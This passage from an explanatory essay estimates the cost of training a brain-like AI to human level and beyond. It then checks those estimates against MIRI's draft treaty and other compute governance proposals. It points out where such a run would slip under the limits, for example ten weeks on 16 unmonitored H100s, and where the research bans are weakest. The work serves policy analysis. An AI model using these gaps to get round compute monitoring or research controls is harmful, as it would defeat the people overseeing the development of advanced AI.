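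Without an algorithm that needs less computation, the group needs more GPUs. About 130 GPUs could fit 32 years of learning into three months if they shared the work perfectly. The learner would also need to receive experience 130 times as fast as a person does. Recordings and simulations can supply it that fast, but a robot in a real kitchen can't. Many copies of the learner could gather experience in parallel, as language models do when they train on many texts at once, but nobody knows whether a brain-like algorithm could merge what the copies learn.

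Training for longer than a human lifetime might also produce a better mind. Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, argues that a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, and that people stop far short of this because they die. Byrnes thinks this is partly true but doubts that it explains most of the difference between 20 years and several hundred million years. If Shulman is right, a developer with more money could keep training and get a better mind than a small group could afford.

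### The cost of finding the method

All these prices are for a single successful run by someone who already knows what to do. If the final run takes less than a quarter of a small group's research computing, as it did at OpenAI, a group planning a $1.9 million run needs a computing budget of more than $7.6 million.

Failed ideas could cost much more. Suppose a group can tell whether a learning algorithm works only by training it to the equivalent of age five. At 10^14 FLOP/s, that takes 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP and costs about $30,000, so trying 100 ideas would cost about $3 million. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the same 100 trials would cost about $30 million. Byrnes expects that a group could reject bad ideas after a few hours on a toy problem, which would save most of this money.

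Byrnes estimates that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 more person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, envisages millions of person-years for the same step. At $300,000 a year per researcher, 30 person-years would cost $9 million, more than the computing in most of these examples. The estimate also covers only the work after the breakthrough. Byrnes says people have already spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns, without success.

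Data might be cheap or very expensive. The group could easily collect the 100 million or so words a child hears, but if the algorithm also has to see, move and try things out, they would have to build robots or a rich simulated world. The estimate of the brain's lifetime computing doesn't include the computing needed to run such a simulation.

Byrnes thinks a start-up or university group could well be first, because far more people are experimenting on small clusters than on huge ones. A group that found a much better algorithm might reach human level on the computers it already had, without adapting the algorithm for a giant data centre. There is some precedent for a small group making a major advance. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto transformed image recognition with AlexNet, a neural network they trained on two gaming GPUs in about a week. But Google introduced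 the Transformer in 2017, and large companies now have more researchers, more computing for experiments and first access to the strongest AI assistants.

I think a large company is more likely to get there first, but not by enough to rely on. A small group would also struggle to keep a lead. Byrnes describes the relevant researchers as playing with toy models and publishing the results, so large companies would read about each step and could repeat it with thousands of times as much computing. Everyone else could use the published results too, and Byrnes expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

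### Which brain estimates would slip under a treaty

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty that would ban AI training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of older models above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. Clusters with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

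The table applies these limits to one brain lifetime. Its times use the treaty's assumptions of 8-bit numbers and half of peak speed, which make each H100 about 2.5 times as fast as in the price estimates.

| Brain's FLOP/s | Lifetime compute (FLOP) | Status under the draft treaty | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | Allowed without approval | 7 days |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | Allowed with approval | 10 weeks |
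| 10^15 | 10^24 | Allowed with approval, just within the ban | 2 years |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | Banned | 200 years |

If Byrnes's estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s is right, a brain-like training run would legally need approval, but a group could finish it in ten weeks on unmonitored chips. With the middle estimate, it would take two years. Scher and colleagues call a run that long somewhat impractical. It would deter many people, but perhaps not a determined group with half a million dollars. The treaty's limits would reliably stop a brain-like run only if the brain performs well over 10^15 FLOP/s.

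The memory limit might cover systems that the FLOP limits miss. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory in total, about as much as 53 RTX 4090s. A mind that needs 100 GB would fit easily in an unmonitored cluster. But 59 terabytes is 46 times the limit, so if Cannell is right about memory, even running a single copy would require a monitored facility.

Other proposals are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which set limits on training, with bans starting at 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. The two that ban training at 10^27 require licensing or monitoring from 10^25. Under those two, a training run that used as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime would be ten times too small to need either, at the middle estimate. If the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, the training run would need licensing or monitoring but would still be legal.

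These limits make more sense for current methods. Training DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the threshold for the strictest ban. Scher and colleagues know that better algorithms would undermine their limits, and they cite the brain as a reason to expect them, since people learn from much less data than AI does.

Their answer is to restrict research as well. They give three reasons:

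- The computation needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, what takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in just over four years, and home computers would eventually become dangerous.
- A single idea can bring years of progress at once. The Transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, worth roughly two years of ordinary progress.
- A completely different kind of AI might need far less computing, and limits on training wouldn't hold if one succeeded.

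The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips and on spreading training across many small sites. Officials could extend the restrictions to brain-inspired AI and the mapping of neural connections if that work seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Medical AI and other narrow uses would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

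Byrnes shares MIRI's fear of superintelligence but thinks restrictions like these have almost no chance. He writes that regulating people who play with toy models and publish the results is "a hell of an ask". He also worries that campaigns against today's language models help researchers who want to replace those models, since these researchers can present themselves as allies.

Byrnes may be too pessimistic about how much a ban could do. Most researchers want a legal job, colleagues and credit for their work. A ban would take all three away from anyone who continued in secret, so it would probably slow the search a good deal. It would do much less to contain a published method or a leaked model. He expects models to leak sooner or later, and adapting one takes far less computing than training it.

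The draft treaty is weakest on runs below 10^22 FLOP. Larger runs may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would see the code. Smaller runs have no such check, although a new learning algorithm would probably show promise there first. Only the research ban would apply at that scale, and enforcing it would depend on finding the researchers rather than the chips.
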